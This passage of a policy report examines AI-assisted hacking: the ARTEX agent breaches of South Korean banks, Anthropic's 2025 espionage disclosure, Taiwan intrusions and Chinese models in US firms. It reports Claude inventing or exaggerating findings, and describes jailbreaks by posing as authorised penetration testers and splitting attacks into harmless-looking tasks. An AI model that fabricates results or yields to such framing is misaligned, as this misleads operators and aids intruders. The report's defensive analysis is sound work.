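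Keeping strong models private also has drawbacks. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and may draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The first problem arises whenever a company decides who gets the best defensive tool. The second is avoidable, because a government can pay for a utility's repairs whether or not a model is public, and repairs are the only measure everyone in this dispute supports.

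In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, replied to the warnings in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that few serious attacks had followed the release of these models. This is the most useful objection because he compares the predictions with events, and any prediction of a wave of attacks within days of release was wrong.

A low count of known attacks is weaker evidence about the longer run. In October the weights had been public for no more than about two months. Victims often take time to discover a break-in and longer to disclose it, and investigators may never learn which model an intruder used. Nobody has usage records for private copies of GLM-5.3 like those Anthropic had for the spying campaign it uncovered. The count could therefore stay low for a while even if there were many attacks.

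Lambert had made two other arguments in an earlier essay, summarised in 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. He objected that critics treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. By UK AISI's figures, however, the gap had narrowed since 2025, which supports the critics more than him. He also pointed out that the weights are of little use without the hardware and software to run them. That is still an obstacle for a lone amateur, but a smaller one for an organised gang, which can rent or steal servers. Japan's institute cites a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model in a cloud account they had taken over, leaving the victim to pay for the computing.

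So the short-term record supports Lambert against the most alarming predictions, but the tests support Anthropic and Brockman on what has become available. Reports that GLM-5.3 was used in real attacks, made in connection with the South Korean banks, are more relevant to the dispute than another benchmark could be.

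## The attacks on South Korean banks

About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, an intruder began breaking into South Korean financial firms using GLM-5.3 and other AI models. On 1 October 2026 Shinhan Bank announced that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. The next day KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank noticed break-in attempts but found no leaks, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

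### From seven firms to 37

The official count rose quickly. The figures below come from Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026), Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026).

| Date | Firms with leaks | Exposed data |
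|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7 | At least 68,000 people |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records |

Two firms accounted for nearly all of the first total. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Yegaram Savings Bank had lost the data of 40,000 people and Shinhan the data of 25,000. The 16 firms on the mid-October list included four banks, four savings banks, two consumer and business lenders, and several payment, cryptocurrency and online investment companies.

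Some of the later growth came from firms searching their systems for signs of earlier intrusions, and some from new break-ins. Daishin Securities detected an intruder on 17 October and later found that the details of 38,490 customers had leaked, according to ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026). In mid-October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the national regulator, was still investigating whether one group had carried out the first 16 attacks. The November figure counts leaks across the whole sector, so it does not measure how much any one attacker took.

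The FSC gave conflicting descriptions of the leaked data. In October it said the data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers (the national identity number), but it had found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked. In November it said the leaks did not include names, identity numbers or account numbers that could enable illegal transactions. Shinhan and Daishin had reported leaked names. The FSC may have meant that no single record contained enough of these details for someone to move money.

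Thieves did take about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses, though their customers' money was untouched.

Police started preliminary inquiries on 1 October and opened a formal investigation five days later. According to *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화* (서, 2026), they enlarged the team from 28 to 43 people on 9 October, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, and said they were working with other countries to block the attack servers. The case may move to the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which had opened a week earlier. The authorities had not publicly identified a suspect by 8 October.

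Investigators may never identify the attackers. The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that South Korean financial firms had suffered 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and that the attackers remained unknown in 16. Ransomware groups, which usually announce themselves to get paid, carried out the other two.

### ARTEX and the models that drive it

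Some of the servers behind the attacks displayed a Chinese phrase naming an "ARTEX" console for autonomous penetration testing. A penetration test is a break-in that a company orders against its own systems to find their weak points, and ARTEX automates much of this work. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, developed ARTEX and that it won a Chinese contest for attack and defence agents in September. Anyone could download it for free from the code-sharing site GitHub.

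ARTEX depends on a separate language model and can do little without one. In a tool of this kind, the user sets a goal, and the program sends it to the model along with the information it has about the target. The model chooses the next step. The program carries out that step with ordinary security software, records the result and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the program reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. Users can connect ARTEX to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or other models, and can change the agents' roles and the order in which they work.

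So an attack with ARTEX depends on both the program and the model. As Japan's AI Safety Institute had found with GLM-5.3, a model that looks harmless in one program may be much more capable in another.

The developer had said that ARTEX was for learning and research, and added a ban on intrusion and data theft after the first news reports. Then he stopped public updates altogether, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). None of this affects copies that people already have. Observers had counted hundreds of servers running ARTEX around the world, according to 김 and 최 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*. Later in October the American security company CrowdStrike reported another user, a group it calls VAPOR PANDA. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the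 group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. ("Panda" is the company's label for groups it links to China.)

### How firm CrowdStrike's findings are

Most public information about the models comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to one internet address, where it found a running copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open. A document in that folder led to a second server, in Hong Kong, with more open folders. These held ARTEX settings and the histories of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents.

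The best-supported finding is which models the attacker used, because it comes from the attacker's own files. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. It is less clear what each model contributed to any particular break-in.

It is also unclear whether the attacker used a Claude model, although they certainly used Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Several news reports say the attacker "asked Claude" for things, but Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models, as the GLM and Grok sessions show. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the account it summarises doesn't identify the model used in the remaining sessions.

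CrowdStrike has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. It infers the language from the attacker's use of ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. It infers the motive from the attacker asking where people sell stolen Korean data and wanting help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. This is decent evidence of an interest in selling, but according to Bot Mutiny, the records contained no specific plan to make money, so the attacker may have broken in first and thought about buyers later.

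The attacker's identity is much less certain. In one session the user asked for a security researcher's CV, giving an age of 26, a university in Guangdong province and a home in Maoming, a city in the same province. According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that Reuters called a phone number from the report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about it. The CV could describe the attacker, a friend or an invented person. CrowdStrike can't firmly link the details to the attacker, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026).

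### Where the model comes from and where the attacker comes from

Two of the three named models are Chinese, and so is ARTEX, but this is very weak evidence of who carried out the attacks. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against blaming China because of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download Chinese models and alter them. By the same reasoning, the use of Grok does not suggest that the attacker was American.

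The Chinese prompts are better evidence, because people tend to give instructions in a language they know well, and this attacker apparently didn't expect strangers to read them. But people speak Chinese in many countries. The network addresses don't establish the attacker's location either. Police had found 28 by 8 October and said that most served to hide the attacker's tracks. Even proof that the attacker was based in Guangdong would not show that the Chinese state was involved. CrowdStrike did not link the attacks to any known group, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and opposed hacking.

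Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and GLM are all foreign-developed models for South Korea. A Korean office that monitored only the Chinese ones would have missed some of the models this attacker used.

### Deposits, inspections and new rules

Customers of the country's five largest banks withdrew money as the news spread. Demand deposits, which customers can take out at any time, fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Fixed-term deposits fell by about 0.3%. The attacks may not explain the whole drop in demand deposits, which also move for ordinary reasons. The five banks also include Woori and NongHyup, which had reported no leaks. Still, the drop of about 20 trillion won was far larger than the 1 billion that thieves stole. KB Kookmin plans to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion, and Woori is considering an increase of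 over 20%.

Regulators inspected 555 financial firms in 12 areas and found deficiencies at 130, or 23.4%. Many of the problems were basic. Firms had not installed security fixes, kept using systems their manufacturers no longer supported, or had nobody watching for intruders at night. Others had weak login controls on systems that face outsiders. These deficiencies were relatively common among payment companies and online investment firms. The FSC later announced checks at 580 firms by the end of November and plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security.

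It is also considering loosening the network separation rules that keep financial firms' internal systems apart from the internet, so that firms could use outside AI services to look for weaknesses. Officials had been discussing the change since June. Loosening the rules carries a risk, because separation may be part of the reason the intruders, who came in through supporting networks, didn't reach the banks' core systems. A bank could get some of the same help by running an open-weight model inside its own network, as Hugging Face did in July, though the strongest such models are Chinese.

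### What the models added

The AI model's main contributions were most likely speed and breadth. Lim thought that human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had let one person target many organisations in a very short time. Both are informed judgements, but nobody can compare the campaign with what the same person would have managed without a model. Conventional scanning software can also check many companies quickly for known weaknesses. A model would help more with working out what to do with each weakness, which used to take a skilled person's time.

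The targets were fairly easy to breach. At one bank the attacker entered a service that loan brokers use to check applications, and at another the attacker entered a system that supports employees' work on mobile phones. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, attributed the limited damage to this indirect route. Other recent breaches in South Korea were far larger, affecting 33 million users of the retailer Coupang in 2025 and nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving in June 2026.

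President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now makes hacking easy even for people without special skills. This case is weak evidence for that, because nobody knows how skilled the attacker was. CrowdStrike found that the attacker combined AI with traditional methods, and the CV, if it is genuine, suggests some background in security. The attacker also left the session histories open to the public, which suggests carelessness but not necessarily a lack of skill.

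The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and used GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model for writing exploits, only as a supplement. That fits Saxe's view that criminals gain less from brilliant exploits than from agents that can help with many ordinary tasks. An attacker doesn't need brilliant exploits to breach a firm that hasn't installed last year's fixes. The campaign may not have needed Chinese models either, since ARTEX also works with American ones and the attacker was already using Grok. Chinese models may have been cheaper or refused less often, but an attacker who lost access to them would have had alternatives.

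### Whether earlier tests gave useful warning

The July assessment of Kimi K3 had already identified, in general terms, a danger to small, weakly defended companies. The Korean banks are not small, but the attacker targeted their weakly defended parts.

The tests were a poor guide to which model posed a threat. V4 Pro, another model in DeepSeek's V4 series, had done poorly in CAISI's hacking test and on UK AISI's ranges. A bank using those results to rank threats would have placed DeepSeek low. But the attacker ran a newer DeepSeek model inside a specialised attack program, against real companies that had not installed security fixes. Evaluators could better match those conditions by also testing models inside the free attack tools that criminals are likely to use.

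A more exact forecast might not have helped much. According to 박 (2026), in *16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토"…금융위, 2차 긴급 대응 회의*, the FSC's secretary general said the commission had repeatedly ordered sector-wide inspections and tighter controls, including after the "Mythos shock", the alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Almost a quarter of the inspected firms still had deficiencies. The FSC's chairman told parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The firms mostly knew, or should have known, what to repair, and better measurements of foreign models would not have fixed those problems.

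### Whether the case answers the defenders of open models

Lambert argued that few serious attacks had followed the release of powerful open-weight models. The Korean campaign rules out the stronger claim that nobody had used such models for real attacks, since an attacker was using GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release. It is much weaker evidence against Lambert's own claim, because it was a single campaign, GLM-5.3 played a supporting part, and the known damage was modest.

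It is also unclear how much the open weights mattered. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a company that sells access to other firms' models, rather than running a private copy. Some resellers pass requests on to the developer. If this one did, DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and cut them off, much as Anthropic can with Claude, and the problem would be poor policing of a service. If the reseller ran its own downloaded copy, only the reseller could have noticed and stopped the attacks, and the problem would be the loss of control that comes with publishing weights.

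The case gives more reason to doubt that a low count of known attacks is reassuring. Investigators could identify ARTEX from a phrase on the attack servers, but they couldn't tell from it which models were used to direct the attack. CrowdStrike learned that from folders the attacker had forgotten to close. A slightly more careful attacker could have stolen the same data without GLM-5.3 appearing in anyone's count.

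## State hacking with American models, and China's warnings about them

CrowdStrike could name the models used in the South Korean attacks only because the attacker had left folders open. Anthropic could identify the model used in a spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025 because the spies' requests to Claude, its own model, passed through its servers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. This complicates the argument for monitoring foreign-developed models, because the hackers were probably Chinese but the model was American.

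### The campaign against about 30 organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed successful break-ins at only a handful of them.

The group had written a program to direct Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools rather than their own malware.

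In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it. A human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying user accounts from a database and sorting them by intelligence value. The operator needed 5 to 20 minutes to decide what to take.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That estimate excludes building the program, which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part in CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude. Claude therefore saved the group a lot of labour, but the group already had capable engineers.

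Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saved labour went into checking.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and authorities. But the group had already broken into some targets' networks, and it seems to have passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude, but it couldn't remove intruders from those networks.

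### What outside experts doubted

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence because many people work them. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces outsiders would need to check them.

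Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made that complaint, and added that defenders could already detect the techniques described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with other companies and researchers. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does sell AI, and its report recommends using AI for defence. But it also had to make the unflattering admission that a false job description had fooled its model.

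Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Those questions remain unanswered. It has become harder to doubt that agents can do such work at all, because by the end of 2026 they had broken into Hugging Face and completed attacks on several simulated company networks.

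Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could run a model privately. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better. In CAISI's tests that same September, Anthropic's Opus 4 was much better than DeepSeek's models at attacking web applications. If that was why the hackers chose Claude, they have less reason to do so now, because downloadable models have improved.

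### What a developer can and can't see

Some state hackers kept using Claude anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments and defence companies in Ukraine and Europe. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

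The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in the city of Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Two members were undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security software and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't say that the group worked for the state. The evidence for that is mixed, since the group collected material that would interest a government and scanned foreign ministries, but its members' hands-on break-ins all targeted victims inside China.

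Anthropic could describe these groups in such detail because it had records of what they asked Claude to do. But a developer can see only which account made a request, not who was using it. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a good guide to who is behind it, since a lone activist with a good model can now do what used to take a team.

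An office that tested only Chinese models would have learned nothing from its tests about any of these campaigns.

### The intrusions in Taiwan

In August 2026 news broke that AI agents had broken into several government bodies in an Asian country. The intrusions had taken place in July. On 12 August the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day operation against a government it didn't name, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. The next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against its agencies, as Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report for Reuters. The two accounts support different claims:

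| Question | Taiwan's ministry | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers get? | No figures; the agencies had dealt with the incident | 85 accounts and about 2,500 personnel records |
| How much did people do? | A mix of manual work and AI agents | "Near-autonomous" |
| Where did it come from? | Overseas, no country named | Not confirmed |
| Which model did it use? | Named only OpenClaw, an agent program | Could not determine |

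Dream's figures come from an archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files that Dream found online, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream says the files reveal confirmed break-ins, but it declined to share the files with Reuters. That leaves some doubt, because an agent's notes can contain invented successes like those Claude reported in 2025.

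The operation used up to eight agents at once. When blocked, the agents searched vulnerability databases and security research for techniques that suited the target, then tried again. They went on to scan Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, Liu quotes Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, calling the operation the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Neither the ministry nor Dream makes that claim. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a person still had to choose the target and set the objective.

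The hacking likely originated in China. The main evidence is that the files contain simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and that Beijing has a long record of hacking Taiwan. Neither fact shows whether the hackers worked for the state.

The case provides even less evidence about foreign-developed models. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are frameworks for directing agents, not models. The hackers got past the model's refusals by calling the attack an authorised penetration test. The same trick had worked on Claude, so it doesn't help to identify the model. Overseas hackers did use AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in July, but the model could have been Chinese or American.

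### Kang Lee's argument about detection

In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, treats that uncertainty as the main danger. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products. Low prices and weak safeguards attract hackers to these models, and outsiders then lose track of them.

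He gives most weight to a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and writing malware. Twice as many attempts need not mean twice as many break-ins, and the groups may have been expanding for other reasons too. But if they had used Claude instead, Anthropic would have had a chance to notice.

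Lee also discusses a more conventional operation. On 26 August the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan, a scanning network, and QTRouter, a relay service. A contractor group had run them since 2018 for clients including China's army and Ministry of State Security, and had targeted NASA and the Senate. QScan's scanning machines reported to central domains that the authorities could seize, but a model on the attackers' own machines has no such central point.

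The argument is sound for a private copy, but DeepSeek can stop hackers who use its own service. A foreign victim has no way to make DeepSeek do so or to learn what it saw. Governments could at least negotiate about that, whereas they would have nobody to negotiate with if the hackers ran downloaded weights.

Even then, the attackers still need servers and relays, and they leave traces in the victim's network. Investigators relied on those traces before AI, although the QScan group kept going for eight years despite them. But without a developer's records, investigators have to find the victims separately and then work out that the same group attacked them. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic could see about 30 targets from one place while the campaign was still running, including targets that may not have noticed anything.

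The origin of the model is also unclear in a newer case. American officials reportedly suspect China-aligned hackers of breaching systems linked to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to International Business Times' *China Is Likely Behind Recent Cyber Attacks On CIA, FBI, USDA* (2026). The hackers may have used ARTEX, the attack program from the South Korean case, but that alone wouldn't show which country's model had directed the attack.

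### Chinese developers and the military

If a Chinese developer works closely with the army, military hackers might get help that no criminal gang could, such as a specially trained model or early access to an unreleased one. The most specific public allegation concerns Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and appears in an annex to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China.

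The committees found that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). But the report doesn't describe what the visitors discussed. Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3 in August, but the visit that month could have been about anything from a sale to a security inspection. The public annex on Zhipu is less than a page long, and outside readers can't check the claim against whatever evidence is in the classified annex that follows.

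The purchasing records that the committees cite are firmer evidence. In October 2024 the military requested GLM models on an office network. In January 2026 it requested servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) also mentions uses in medical records and software development.

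These notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to practise hacking with Chinese models. They aren't evidence of a live operation, and IANS notes that the committees identified none. They also don't show that the developers cooperated, because the army can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

An older connection is more indirect. Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg story, reports that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. That past funding doesn't establish who directs the company now. Overall, the evidence makes contact between Zhipu and the military likely but doesn't show what that contact involves. For someone defending a network, the military's access to capable models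 matters more, and open release has already provided that access.

### China's warning about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chinese officials make much the same argument about American models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, described six risks from AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now endanger China's critical infrastructure by finding flaws in bulk and automatically linking them into attacks.

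His warning rests on capability, like most American warnings about GLM and Kimi, and he didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China. He has good evidence of that capability, since the strongest American models were still ahead of the Chinese ones at both writing exploits and completing whole attacks.

Chen's ministry is an interested party, and Klein thought the 2025 campaign had served its goals. Chen said nothing about China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen put political security first among his six risks, ahead of hacking, because hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply. The White House had similarly asked CAISI to look for software flaws and Communist Party talking points.

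Anthropic's ability to monitor how people use Claude is reassuring to an American official, but a Chinese official sees a foreign company that holds the records and answers to the American government. If an American agency used Mythos against a Chinese power grid, nobody in China could inspect the requests, and a Chinese laboratory can't download Mythos to test what it can do. The loss of visibility that Lee describes is already normal for Chinese defenders facing a closed American model.

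Chen objected to "closed-source ecosystems" and American export controls, and called AI an "international public good". This position suits China, whose developers lead in open-weight models. It is also a reasonable complaint for a security service that cannot test the models it is worried about.

### What CAICT tests

China tests AI models systematically, but the published results are for its own models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with an industry alliance. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. The 2026 round includes tests of coding models, AI agents used for security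 work, and smartphones.

In July 2025 CAICT reported on the safety of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". A later report described an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit them. CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models at around the same time. CAISI's findings are harder to dismiss as trade policy because a Chinese state body reached compatible conclusions about Chinese models.

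CAICT's work is less useful as a warning to businesses because it leaves most of the reported results anonymous. Its participants volunteer and receive a certificate, whereas CAISI tests Chinese models without asking their developers. CAICT doesn't appear to have published anything like CAISI's estimates of how far a foreign model could get in an attack. China's regulator requires public-facing AI services to pass a security review before launch, but that requirement doesn't cover an American model that nobody offers in China.

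### Does mutual monitoring calm or feed the rivalry?

There is little direct evidence on this, and the few relevant episodes mostly point towards more suspicion. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms declined to meet advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The advisers had arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. In December China said it was "gravely concerned" by a report that a new CIA unit tells American AI companies where Chinese developers are advancing or struggling (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*).

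Beijing objected to intelligence work on behalf of its companies' competitors, and the firms avoided a delegation during a dispute over copying, so neither episode was a reaction to public testing. Testing published weights is much less provocative because it requires no espionage and the other side can repeat many of the tests. The results can also favour a rival, as when CAISI's tests largely confirmed DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro in science and mathematics. Public testing does intensify the rivalry when an official uses the results to advertise, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with "American AI dominates".

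Americans can measure the Chinese models they worry about, while Chinese testers have to rely on what Anthropic, OpenAI and British or American institutes publish about closed American models. A security service that can't measure a threat will probably assume the worst. Detailed public reports on American models, such as UK AISI's, may therefore do more to calm Beijing than another report on GLM, though they could just as easily confirm its fears.

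The two governments share some worries. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator released new guidance on AI that treats loss of control over the technology as a core risk. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) used Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 to argue for cooperation over barriers. That argument is convenient for state media, but it has some truth in it. The Changsha group is a more practical test of cooperation. Anthropic, an American company, caught Chinese-speaking hackers whose hands-on victims were Chinese, so Chinese businesses had as much reason as anyone to want its findings. Anthropic's account of the case mentions banning the accounts and adding monitoring, but not warning those businesses.

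## Chinese models inside American companies: hidden flaws and unknown use

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating why American companies were building products on Chinese models. The chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, both Republicans, wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They added the food delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists their questions, including where the models came from, how their developers had trained them and whether American companies had affordable alternatives.

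All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, and the chairmen published a 50-page report on 20 November. The report presents the companies as examples, not as a representative sample. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which is based on about the first 20 pages of the report, found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law.

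### What the three companies were using

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb told Reuters its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. Both statements can be true, because a company can use mostly American models and still use a Chinese one to answer customers.

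DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low threshold for a company of its size, so DoorDash was probably experimenting with many models more than relying heavily on them.

Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then had it practise programming tasks. An Anysphere executive said in VentureBeat that about a quarter of the total computing went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

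Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no agreement with one. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining risks are that the models may have flaws and that companies may come to depend on them.

### How far the models have spread, and why

The committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that their share of the world's AI use grew from about 1% in late 2024 to about 30% a year later. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans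 urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

These measures leave a lot out. One download may serve a single hobbyist or 80,000 customer conversations a day. OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, so it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run private copies of a model. The numbers are good evidence that Chinese models are popular with people who want an open or cheap model, but they don't show how much American business software depends on Chinese models.

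American companies have clear reasons to adopt Chinese models. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. VentureBeat suggests that Anysphere may have passed over OpenAI's gpt-oss because it uses about 5 billion of its weights for each piece of text it processes, while Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion, and because some developers had found that gpt-oss lost skills under heavy extra training. In July, the chairmen granted that cost, customisation and independence from a few suppliers were practical reasons to choose a Chinese model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

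Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reported that Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The motive is hard to prove, but the warning about costs follows from the committees' own finding that American developers offered nothing comparable at the same price.

### Tracing a renamed model

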